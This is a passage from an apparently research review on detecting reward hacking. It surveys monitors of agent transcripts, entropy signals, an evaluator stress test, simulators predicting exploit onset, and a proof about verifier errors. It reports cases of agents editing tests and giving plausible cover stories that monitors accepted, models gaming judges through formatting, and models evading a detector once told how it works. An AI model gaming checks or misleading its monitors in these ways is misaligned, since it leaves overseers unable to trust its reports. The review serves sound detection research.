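This problem already affects monitors that read the logs of an agent's work. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find the exploits in transcripts from a benchmark the researchers had built. On the self-contained problems, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits. On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%, and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In some of the cases they missed, the agent had given a plausible reason for its change. One agent had to stop a program from using outdated settings, but an altered test required those settings to take priority. The agent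 satisfied the test and said it was preserving compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted that explanation.

The monitors also flagged some transcripts from the original, solvable tasks. The researchers read a sample of these by hand and found that most were real exploits, so the flag rate on these tasks is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares hidden tests, language-model judges and an alarm for edited test files against human review, using programming problems where agents could hard-code the expected answers or edit the tests. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. This counts against relying on the gap between visible and hidden test results, which *SpecBench* uses. An honest program with a bug also fails hidden tests, and reading the code is often a quicker way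 to tell a bug from an exploit. But the result applies to unambiguous exploits, and the software repairs in *ImpossibleBench* show that a judge can do much worse when the exploit comes with a justification.

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language-model monitor on the logs of its own evaluations. A run counted as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. The monitor labelled both whole runs and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor still misses some cases, AISI reasonably treats its rates as lower bounds. However, a lower bound can't establish that one model cheats less than another, since the monitor may miss more of the first model's exploits.

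### When exploitation will begin

A developer might be able to predict whether exploitation is likely to take over during training by measuring how often the untrained model already exploits the evaluator. In *SimHack*, Deng and colleagues tested this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using two planted loopholes and models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are exploits. This is later than the onset in CHERRL, where a feature could qualify once about a fifth of answers had earned the bonus.

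The initial rate of exploitation did not determine when a model reached the halfway point. Some models that exploited the loophole more often at first took much longer to get there than models that rarely exploited it at first. The same starting model also reached it at very different times depending on the training recipe (the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem). Lyu and colleagues had found that the most frequently rewarded exploit is usually the first to spread, but they compared exploits within a single run. The frequency of an exploit may help predict which exploit will spread first without predicting when it will spread.

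Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it, so more attempts per problem should make exploitation start earlier. If 2% of a model's attempts at a problem are exploits, the chance of at least one exploit is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation did start earlier with more attempts. Moving from easy problems to hard ones also made exploitation worse.

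Their program predicts the onset by simulating how behaviour changes, without training the network itself. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities S of three outcomes: a correct solution, an exploit and anything else. At every step it draws a batch of outcomes B from these probabilities and updates them according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where ⊙ means that each probability has its own multiplier. The multipliers α strengthen or weaken existing behaviour, and β adds new behaviour, including behaviour that spreads from other problems. Suppose the probabilities are 20%, 2% and 78%, the multipliers are 1.2, 2 and 0.9, and β is zero. The products are 0.24, 0.04 and 0.702, and dividing by their sum gives 24.4%, 4.1% and 71.5%. (The real program applies this kind of update to a logarithmic form of the probabilities.)

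The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight unseen recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3%, about half the error from five real training runs of each recipe. Simulation can do better than real training because a hundred simulated runs take little compute and average out much of the chance variation. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. By simulating different orders for the same problems, the researchers also found orders that delayed the onset by 96.6%, so training could go on for almost twice as long before exploitation took over.

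The simulator learns from runs whose exploits a detector has already labelled, and the new recipe must draw its problems from the same pool. The simulator can predict how fast a known exploit will spread, but it would count an exploit the detector missed as a correct solution.

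## Policy entropy during training

Deng and colleagues' simulator can predict the spread of an exploit only after someone has labelled examples of it. Policy entropy, which measures how varied a model's choices are, requires no labels. It might fall sharply when a model finds an exploit and keeps repeating it, but it also falls in training without exploitation, so it is useful as a signature only if exploitation affects the size, direction or timing of the change in entropy.

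### How a reward changes entropy

Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 40% of its attempts, exploits the checker in another 40% and fails in the remaining 20%. The entropy of these three outcomes is 1.05 nats. If the checker rewards only honest solutions, training might raise their share to 80% and shrink the other two shares in proportion, which lowers the entropy to 0.63 nats. If the checker rewards only exploits and their share rises to 80% in the same way, the entropy also falls to 0.63 nats, because it depends only on the three probabilities and not on which behaviour each one belongs to.

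Entropy can also rise before it falls. The table shows this for a model that rarely exploits the checker at first and is rewarded only when it does.

| Exploit | Honest solution | Failure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 8% | 0.38 |
| 50% | 46% | 4% | 0.83 |
| 95% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.21 |

Entropy more than doubles while the exploit displaces the honest behaviour, then drops below its starting value. A monitor could look for this rise and fall, but entropy would change in the same way if the 2% behaviour were a correct method and the 90% behaviour a common mistake. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that rare solutions coincide with higher entropy during training and treats high entropy as a sign of useful exploration.

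Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a general rule for the direction of the change. For an idealised form of reinforcement learning, one update changes the entropy H by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\,A(a)\big),$$

where π(a) is the probability of answer a, A(a) is its score minus the average score, and η is the size of the update. The covariance is positive when the answers the model already prefers are also the ones that score well. In the 40/40/20 example it is 0.055, so entropy falls. In the first row of the table it is −0.071, so entropy rises.

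The covariance rule explains changes in entropy better than it precisely predicts them. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* compared the covariance estimate with the actual entropy changes at individual tokens in three models and found correlations between about zero and 0.05. Its own estimate, which also accounts for the entropy at each token, reached 0.39 to 0.42. This estimate follows the same basic logic but adds the effect of penalties. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it. In the paper's experiments, entropy collapsed quickly when a model was trained only on its correct answers and stayed high when training used only its incorrect answers. These effects do not depend on whether the evaluator was right to give the reward or penalty.

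### Entropy in successful training

Cui and colleagues also measured entropy during successful training. They trained 11 language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. To avoid reward hacking, they chose problems whose answers a program can check. A model can still exploit such checks, but these models also improved on separate test problems, which is good evidence that they learned real skills.

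Entropy fell in every run without a special intervention to prevent it. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The relation between the two fits a simple formula,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where R is accuracy on the test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at an entropy of 0.5, and 50% at zero. The model has then used up its entropy, and b − a is the highest accuracy it can reach. In this sense the model buys reward with entropy.

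For one family of models, Cui and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

Plotting this curve requires an estimate of the true score, because R is accuracy on separate problems. A developer who has that estimate could look directly for a decline in accuracy, without checking whether accuracy fails to improve as the curve predicts when entropy falls. If the developer plots the proxy score instead, an exploit that raises that score while lowering entropy could produce a similar curve. The constants also change with the model and the training data, so the developer would have to fit a new curve for each system.

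Training can succeed without this fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, at most 0.2% of all tokens. This kept entropy more than ten times as high as in an ordinary run after its entropy had levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% on seven mathematics tests with this method and 45.8% without it. Cui and colleagues caution that the formula may not be universal, because other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and training data.

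Ordinary optimizer settings can also change whether entropy rises or falls. GRPO usually stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the model wrote the answer, and applies a similar limit to decreases. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, made these limits depend on how likely the token already was. Loosening the upper limit for unlikely tokens and tightening it for likely ones made entropy rise steadily, while the corresponding change to the lower limit made it fall steadily. They also designed schedules that raise and lower entropy during a run. One schedule starts pushing entropy up whenever it drops to 20% of its initial level. A monitor calibrated on ordinary runs could wrongly flag each of these planned reversals as a change in the model's behaviour.

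### Collapse to short answers and to long ones

Exploitation should be easiest to see in entropy when the evaluator rewards low entropy directly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Testing generated code requires someone to write the tests, so some researchers have tried rewarding a model for its own confidence instead. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with four such rewards. One is the average entropy per token with the sign reversed. Another, called probability disparity, is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The proxy score is the model's confidence, and the true score is its accuracy on separate programming problems.

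The confidence rewards helped briefly. With the entropy reward, accuracy peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps, higher than the 15.4% that ordinary GRPO with real tests reached after 100. Confidence then kept rising while accuracy fell or stagnated. By step 100, the model's entropy, estimated as the average of −ln(p) over the tokens it wrote, had dropped from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 with the confidence rewards, but only to 0.92 with real tests.

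The collapsed models did not all behave alike. The table shows their answer length and accuracy at the end of training, by the number of answers the model wrote per problem at each step. Answers were about 7,300 tokens long at the start of training and could not exceed 8,192.

| Reward | Length, 16 answers | Length, 12 answers | Accuracy, 16 answers | Accuracy, 12 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy per token | about 8,100 | under 1,400 | 13.9% | 12.9% |
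| High probability of the chosen tokens | about 8,000 | 1,080 | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Probability disparity | about 8,180 | 950 | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Self-certainty (distance from a uniform choice) | under 650 | 3,000–3,200 | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Real tests (GRPO) | 5,300–5,800 | 5,300–5,800 | 15.4% | 15.3% |

With three of the four confidence rewards, the model ended up writing answers of nearly the maximum length in one setting and very short ones in the other. The reward is an average per token, so a short answer can score well, and so can a long one whose words are easy to predict. Entropy was close to zero in both cases, but a monitor for shrinking answers would have missed the long ones.

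These lengths should be read with caution. The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, which may explain why self-certainty did less damage with 12 answers per problem, where training stopped after 70 steps instead of 200. Jin and colleagues report that with 16 answers per problem, all four confidence rewards had shortened answers to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100, but they do not explain how three of these runs could have reached maximum length by steps 150 to 170.

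Even in this favourable case, good runs would be hard to separate from bad ones, because entropy and answer length fell in a run that really improved. When Jin and colleagues reused each batch of answers for three rounds of updates, training on real tests gave the highest accuracy in that comparison, 17.7%, while entropy fell to 0.66 and answers shrank to about 3,600 tokens.

The confidence rewards made the model more confident in its correct and incorrect programs alike, so its confidence became a worse guide to which programs worked. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise associates more severe entropy collapse with a larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy. This mismatch is closer to a sign of trouble than low entropy is, but measuring it requires knowing which answers are correct.

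### Low entropy on familiar problems

Entropy also depends on what a model has been trained on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on prompts from other domains. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, tried to use such differences to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark's problems. They put half of the problems from two mathematics competitions into a model's training data and held back the rest.

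The entropy collapse was stronger on the problems that training had rewarded, but it also occurred on problems outside the training set. Tao and colleagues concluded that entropy alone was unreliable and added an active test. They ask the model to solve a problem, then show it its own solution and ask for a different one. They compare how entropy varies from token to token in the two answers. If the patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the answers are 400 and 500 tokens long, the score is 0.9 × 400/500, or 0.72. A high score suggests that the model can't depart from the approach it learned in training. Tao and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 30% over earlier methods, which did little better than guessing.

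The test detects familiarity. A model that repeatedly used an honest method on a problem during training may have just as much difficulty switching methods as one that repeatedly used an exploit. Low entropy on training problems is therefore likely to cause false alarms when used to detect exploitation, though asking for a second solution might be worth testing on known exploits.

### Adding the reward curve

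If a fall in entropy is ambiguous, a monitor could also check whether the reward is still rising. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Long-MDR* while training a research agent that can search the web and examine images up to 75 times in one task. They count a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it lasts and the reward has stopped rising. They then return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resume training with a lower learning rate and a stronger bonus for varied behaviour.

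The rule makes sense for detecting a model that has stopped exploring too soon, which is its purpose, but it would work badly for detecting exploitation. The proxy score usually rises while an exploit spreads, so the rule would not trigger during that time. It might trigger once nearly every attempt used the exploit and the score could rise no further, but it might also trigger for a model that had mastered the task without the exploit.

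In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) use separate measurements for separate problems. They interpret falling entropy together with rising KL divergence from the starting model as policy concentration, and rising KL divergence with stable entropy as a policy that has moved without becoming much narrower. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with either 4 or 16 answers per problem. Entropy fell and KL divergence rose in every run, most strongly in the 7-billion-parameter model.

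For reward hacking, they look instead for a lag between the reward on training problems and the reward on held-out problems. Each curve gets a progress measure,

$$u(t)=\frac{R(t)-R_0}{R_\infty-R_0},$$

where R₀ is the reward at the start and R_∞ the plateau that a fitted curve predicts. Suppose the training reward started at 20%, has a plateau of 80% and now stands at 65%. Its progress is 0.75. If the held-out reward started at 20%, has a plateau of 60% and now stands at 40%, its progress is only 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues interpret such a lag as reward hacking, and they found it in two of the three models when training used 4 answers per problem.

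Measuring this separately from entropy is sensible, because a model can become less varied and still improve on new problems. But the lag may be ordinary overfitting. The reward compared the model's final answer with the known solution, and Ghosh and colleagues do not show that either model exploited a flaw in that comparison. A model would show the same lag if it memorised some training answers or learned methods that suited only the training problems. The measurements are also weakest where the lag appeared. With 4 answers per problem, the curves fitted to these two models' held-out results had an R² of only about 0.55 to 0.69, and the progress measure depends on those fits.

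A real exploit might produce no lag between training and held-out reward. If a checker accepts any negative number, as it did with one of the flaws planted in the TRACE experiments, the exploit also works on held-out problems, and both rewards rise together. The progress measure also removes differences in level, so a training reward that climbs from 20% to 90% looks the same as a held-out reward that climbs from 20% to 30% if both reach their plateaus at the same rate.

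Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a drop in entropy is more worrying if it comes before the reward levels off, because their simplified model of training stops being accurate at that point. But an early drop would be a misleading sign of exploitation, since most of the fall in Cui and colleagues' successful runs came while accuracy was still rising quickly.

### How often healthy runs would raise an alarm

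A direct test would identify when exploitation began, record entropy before and after that point, and compare it with entropy in healthy runs of the same model on the same tasks. CHERRL would suit this test because its judge can be run with or without a planted bias. The studies by Cui, Jin, Ghosh and their colleagues recorded entropy but did not identify when a particular exploit began, so they leave open whether entropy changes distinctively at that point. They also trained only language models, so they provide no evidence about games or robots.

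Transferring an alarm to robots would also be difficult because the entropy of a continuous action depends on the unit of measurement. A language model samples from a finite list of tokens, so its entropy can't fall below zero. A driving policy may instead sample an acceleration from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, whose entropy is ln σ + 1.42. This is negative when σ is small, and expressing the acceleration in centimetres rather than metres per second squared adds 4.6 without changing the policy. The change in entropy over a run doesn't depend on the unit, but a threshold such as 20% of the starting value would have no consistent meaning. The distances between action distributions that Pan and colleagues used avoid this problem, but computing them requires a trusted policy for comparison.

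In existing language-model experiments, an alarm triggered by entropy below 0.25 would have separated the four confidence rewards at step 100 from training on real tests. It would have missed a run with the probability-disparity reward and a KL penalty, which ended at an entropy of 0.32 and whose accuracy fell from 15.9% to 14.1%. It would also have falsely flagged successful runs in Cui and colleagues' experiments, where entropy fell almost to zero. An alarm for any sustained fall in entropy would catch more exploitation but flag nearly all ordinary training. If 5 of 100 training runs involve exploitation and entropy falls in all 100, this alarm has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

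## One detector tested on games, simulated robots and language models

Trying one detector on several kinds of system is a direct way to test whether exploitation leaves the same trace everywhere. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) report doing this with 15 games and control tasks and four kinds of writing task. Their paper revises the 2025 study by Shihab and colleagues, which covered only games and control.

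They report precision of 78.4% and recall of 81.7% for games and control, and 74.2% and 78.6% for writing. The appendices show that a different method produced each pair of figures, so the results are not the strong evidence for a domain-independent signature that they would be if one method had produced both.

### Altering what should and should not matter

The new method, the Evaluator Stress Test, changes a feature of an answer that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, and checks whether the score falls. An honest answer should keep most of its score, but one that relies on that feature to exploit the evaluator should not. Researchers tested navigation agents in much the same way by turning off sliding in the Habitat simulator.

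For a written answer y with proxy score J(y), a program produces five versions with a different layout and the same meaning, and five with the same layout and different wording. It then computes how far the score drops on average in each case:

$$\Delta_{\text{format}} = J(y) - \text{average } J(\text{reformatted } y), \qquad \Delta_{\text{content}} = J(y) - \text{average } J(\text{reworded } y).$$

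The test statistic is the share of the total drop that comes from the layout,

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant. Suppose a judge gives an answer 0.8, its reformatted versions 0.5 on average, and its reworded versions 0.7. The drops are 0.3 and 0.1, so G is about 0.75. Akter and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6 using answers that people had labelled, so they would flag this one.

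The method works only if the altered versions keep the original meaning. One network checks that each version is similar in meaning to the original, and another checks that the two imply each other. When a layout change failed these checks, the false-alarm rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%. The checks are imperfect, since people who reviewed samples considered only 87% of the versions equivalent to the originals. *RATE* (2024), which rewrites answers to measure what a reward model rewards, describes the same difficulty. Nobody has a correct rewrite to compare with, so a rewrite's quality is a matter of judgement.

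Requiring paraphrases to keep the meaning also makes Δ_content a poor measure of how much the score depends on the answer's content. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language-model judges, treats both layout changes and paraphrases as changes that should not affect the score. If a judge gives every paraphrase the same score as the original, Δ_content is zero, and G is close to 1 for almost any answer that loses score from reformatting, however small the loss. Deleting an argument or inserting an error would be a better test of content.

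The content half of the stress test added little. The full detector had an F1 score of 0.734, which fell to 0.717 without the paraphrases and to 0.696 without the layout changes. Removing the whole stress test lowered the score about as much as removing the layout changes alone.

### A ratio that leaves its range

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither drop is negative. G exceeds 1 in their own example of an exploit, in which a judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headers, while people gave it 5.1. The answer's Δ_format is 0.31 and its Δ_content is −0.12, because the paraphrases scored higher than the original, so G is 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6.

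That value causes no problems by itself because 1.6 is also above the threshold. The other rows of this table show that slightly different numbers do cause problems.

| Drop after reformatting | Drop after rewording | G | Flagged at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.6 | yes |
| 0.13 | −0.12 | 13 | yes |
| 0.11 | −0.12 | −11 | no |
| −0.31 | 0.12 | 1.6 | yes |

As the answer's dependence on layout shrinks, G rises from 1.6 to 13 and then jumps to −11. The answer in the last row scores higher after reformatting, so its score can't come from its layout. It still has the same G as the exploit in the first row, because reversing both signs leaves the ratio unchanged.

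The sign matters for the main results too. On the summarising task, layout changes such as adding headers raised scores by 0.23 on average, and paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. Akter and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of format. But by their own formula the drops are −0.23 and 0.08, which means the answers had not yet fully exploited the judge's tendency to score headers higher. They may have reported the changes with the opposite sign, but G is 1.5 either way, so it can't show whether they did.

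The paper also offers a theorem. If G is above a threshold τ, the proxy score should exceed the true score on average by at least

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,\Delta_{\text{content}} - \delta,$$

where δ, at most 0.15, allows for small changes in true quality caused by the alterations. (A further term, for errors in the checks on meaning, only weakens the bound.) With τ at 0.6, the fraction is 1.5. For the answer full of bullet points, the guaranteed gap is 1.5 × (−0.12) − 0.15, or −0.33. The theorem therefore allows the judge to have underrated this answer by 0.33. Even with δ at zero, the bound is −0.18. It can never be positive unless paraphrasing lowers the score, so it gives no warning about an answer whose score depends on layout alone.

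The proof also has a gap, because it requires that the evaluator not underrate the reformatted answer, and the theorem doesn't state this condition. The earlier answer scored 0.8, then 0.5 after reformatting and 0.7 after rewording. Suppose people would rate every version 0.8. G is 0.75, and if the alterations contain no errors, the theorem implies that the judge overrates the original by at least 0.15. But the judge rates the original correctly and underrates the reformatted version. Its sensitivity to layout is a flaw, but doesn't show that a policy has gained an undeserved score.

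### Results on written answers

Even a badly behaved ratio might separate exploits from honest answers in practice. Akter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising posts, following instructions, handling unsafe requests, and answering questions at length with citations. They used two training methods and two judges, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving 32 combinations of model, task, method and judge. Three people labelled 1,200 response pairs and found exploitation in 17.1% of them.

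The detector combined the stress test with two other monitors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. The precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% are only for the smaller model trained with DPO to summarise posts for GPT-4. Over all 1,200 items, the figures were 71.7% and 75.2%. Adding the stress test to the other two monitors raised the F-1 score by four percentage points. A detector based only on length scored 0.534.

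The detector carried over well within written answers. With thresholds set on the smaller Llama model, it had an F-1 score of 0.732 on that model, 0.741 on a Mistral model and 0.727 on a Qwen model. It scored 0.709 with kinds of alteration that the researchers had not used before, such as reordering sentences or making the tone more casual. This is good evidence that one threshold can work for several writing tasks and model families. However, the judges probably rewarded similar layouts throughout, so a similar exploit was available each time.

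The labels may also make the detector look more accurate than it is. According to Akter, Shihab and Sharma's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the paper does not include the full instructions given to the people who labelled the answers. If those instructions described bullet points and headers as signs of exploitation, the labels would match the detector's results partly because both relied on the same features.

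To see what the stress test misses, the researchers built three sets of 150 exploits that don't depend on layout. The table gives the share of each kind of exploit that the monitors caught.

| Kind of exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking | All monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
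| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test caught between 11% and 18% of these exploits, only two or three times the rate at which it flags honest answers (about 6%). Removing bullet points does not change an invented citation. A different alteration, such as replacing the citations, might expose it, but someone would first have to suspect the citations.

### Human ratings and the judge drift apart

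Correlation tracking did much better on those exploits because it compares the judge's scores with human ratings. When GPT-4 judged the summaries, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last, and the monitor raised an alarm at the fourth. With the Llama judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the alarm came at the third checkpoint. Across all conditions, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before people stopped preferring the trained model's answers.

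This warning requires human ratings at every checkpoint, because judge scores alone can't show how well the judge agrees with people. Akter and colleagues collected those ratings, but they describe the monitor as needing no human labels after an initial calibration. Their written protocol also reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them, so a developer who followed it would not have received either alarm when the researchers did.

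As with the robot simulators, the correlation would also miss an exploit that raised every score by the same amount.

### How the game results were produced

The 15 environments were five Atari games, four simulated robots that walk or run, three grid mazes and three worlds designed to encourage exploitation. The researchers trained policies with five reinforcement learning algorithms and collected 15,247 episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of them and found exploitation in 21.3%. For the remaining 13,091, the researchers counted an episode as exploitation if at least three of their six detectors flagged it. They rightly left these episodes out of the precision and recall, which would otherwise have compared the detectors with labels based on their own output.

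The main text describes a stress test for this setting that would alter the physics, the boundaries of the world or the noise in the sensors. But the six detectors in the appendix are all passive monitors, which make no such alterations. Their precision and recall, including the separate figures for each category of exploit, are identical to those of Shihab and colleagues, who did not use a stress test. The 78.4% and 81.7% are therefore results for an older set of monitors, and the paper gives no results for the stress test on games or robots.

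The older monitors are still a useful comparison because only two of the six use the true score. The researchers removed one monitor at a time and measured the F1 score of the rest.

| Monitor removed | What it examines | F-1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.800 |
| Ratio of proxy to true score | both scores | 0.758 |
| Correlation of proxy and true score | both scores | 0.759 |
| Unusual sequences of actions | actions | 0.787 |
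| Scores outside the normal range | proxy score | 0.789 |
| Abnormal reward statistics | proxy score | 0.792 |
| Tampering with the reward code | system records | 0.796 |

Removing either of the two monitors that use the true score lowered performance by about four points, while removing any other monitor lowered it by at most 1.3. This is partly because those two target the most common categories of exploit. Still, the result is consistent with the evidence from reward models and GPU kernels that abnormal scores alone are a weak sign of exploitation.

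The monitors also flagged legitimate new strategies, which accounted for 42% of a sample of 50 false alarms. One simulated runner set off the alarm for unusual actions when it tried moving backwards early in training, and this exploration eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. When the researchers recreated the CoastRunners boat race, the ratio monitor flagged the circling boat as an exploit, but it did so by comparing points with progress towards finishing the race, which required someone to specify that finishing was the goal.

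### What carried over

Akter and colleagues count a component as transferable if, without modification, it keeps at least 90% of its performance in the new domain. The table shows which components they judged transferable.

| Component | Games and robots | Language models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation tracking | proxy and true scores | judge's scores and human ratings | transfers directly |
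| Alterations | physics and states | layout and wording | needs redesign |
| Checks on the alterations | physical limits | similarity of meaning | needs redesign |
| Combining monitors by vote | six monitors | three monitors | transfers directly |
| Timing of exploitation | episodes 200 to 800 | checkpoints 3 to 7 | similar |

The stress test is in the second and third rows, so according to the researchers it doesn't work in a new domain until someone redesigns it. The voting procedure carried over, but correlation tracking was the only monitor common to both sets. The similar timing is also weak evidence, because "the middle of training" depends on when the developer decides to stop.

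That leaves correlation tracking, for which the paper reports an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.821 in games and 0.798 in language models. The first figure matches the detailed results. The second is harder to confirm, because no detailed table gives it for language models, and the table of game results lists 0.798 for the unusual-action monitor instead. The match may be a coincidence, but the evidence for direct transfer depends on the language-model figure.

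The monitor also needed a different alarm threshold for the language models. In games, it raised an alarm when the correlation had dropped by more than 0.5. For the language models, it did so after drops of 0.15 and 0.12. The full drop from 0.84 to 0.61 was only 0.23, so the threshold from the games would not have triggered an alarm.

Correlation tracking needs true scores. Experts had to define these for each game, and people had to rate the summaries, so only the correlation calculation was the same across domains. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs well-defined true objectives and is of limited use where people disagree about them.

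The full set of monitors transferred poorly even between kinds of simulated environment. When the researchers trained the set on Atari games, simulated robots or grid mazes and tested it on another of the three, its F-1 score was between 0.64 and 0.72, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 when they trained and tested it on the same kind. The researchers' standard for transfer was 90% of the same-kind performance, and none of the six transfers reached it. The performance of Polynomaly's detectors had also varied widely from task to task, although they used a trusted policy instead of the true score.

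Detectors trained on labelled text can fail after much smaller changes. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to recognise exploits, using either open-ended or multiple-choice answers. The table gives its AUROC.

| Training examples | Tested on open-ended answers | Tested on multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.783 | 0.587 |
| Open-ended answers | 0.997 | 0.445 |
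| Multiple-choice answers | 0.492 | 0.999 |

Training the detector on either format made it nearly perfect on that format and worse than before on the other. This may be partly because the formats contain different behaviours, since flattery appears only in the multiple-choice examples. But a detector that had learned a general sign of exploitation should have improved on both.

Exploitation seems to spread between tasks more easily than detectors transfer between them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a language model trained to game coding tests also became more flattering. Its rate of flattery rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although this was never rewarded. Yet the study's detectors transferred poorly between flattery and gamed code, so a common tendency can produce different behaviours that a single detector doesn't reliably catch.

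### When exploits are rare

When exploits are rare, most of the detector's alarms would be false even if it performed as reported. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 answers, using the 78.6% recall and 6.2% false-alarm rate that Akter and colleagues report for their standard settings.

| Share of answers that are exploits | Exploits caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
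| 17.1%, as in the experiments | 1,344 | 514 | 72% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |

At the rate of cheating in the experiments, 72% of the detector's alarms are correct. At a cheating rate of 1%, close to the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests of agents, about eight in nine alarms would be false. To keep a precision of 72% at that rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, a twentieth of the reported one. Stricter checks on the altered answers cut the false-alarm rate to 3.1%, but they also cut recall to 71.3%. With these checks, precision at a 1% cheating rate would rise only to 19%.

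The detector performs worse when a model tries to avoid detection. When the researchers gave models a description of the stress test and told them to evade it, recall fell to 68.7% and the false alarm rate rose to 12.3%. At an exploit rate of 1%, precision would be about 5%.

The same detector can be more useful for judging batches than single answers. Akter and colleagues intervene in training only when the detector flags more than 10% of a batch, for example by lowering the scores of the flagged answers. People preferred the resulting model's answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 52.1% without intervention and 54.2% with extra computing power alone. At the reported error rates, an average batch crosses the 10% threshold when about 5% of its answers are exploits, so a large batch with no exploits would rarely trigger an intervention. But this depends on knowing the false-alarm rate, which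 rose to 14.8% with looser checks on meaning. At that rate, a typical batch with no exploits would trigger an intervention.

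## What the training record cannot reveal

Most of the detectors that worked in earlier experiments relied on outside knowledge, such as human ratings, labelled exploits or a policy that people had checked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by Moya, Thornley and Lin, proves that no training log, however detailed, can replace that knowledge if the log's only information about correctness comes from the evaluator.

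The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. It assumes that the check accepts every correct answer but may also accept wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and let q, the hacked share, be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers then make up p(1 − q) of all answers. The paper counts every accepted wrong answer as a hack, even if it is an honest attempt at a program with a bug that the tests missed.

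### How reward rises while correctness falls

Suppose that during training p, the share of answers the evaluator accepts, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, while q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The average reward equals p, so the developer sees an improvement. But the share of all answers that are correct and accepted falls from 0.45 to 0.42, and the share that are wrong and accepted rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

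Correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards exploits, and the right side is the correctness gained as the check accepts more answers. If p and q rise at constant rates in the example, the left side starts at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and the right side starts at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so correctness rises at first. By the end, the left side is 0.21 and the right side is 0.12. Correctness peaks at about 0.454, a quarter of the way through.

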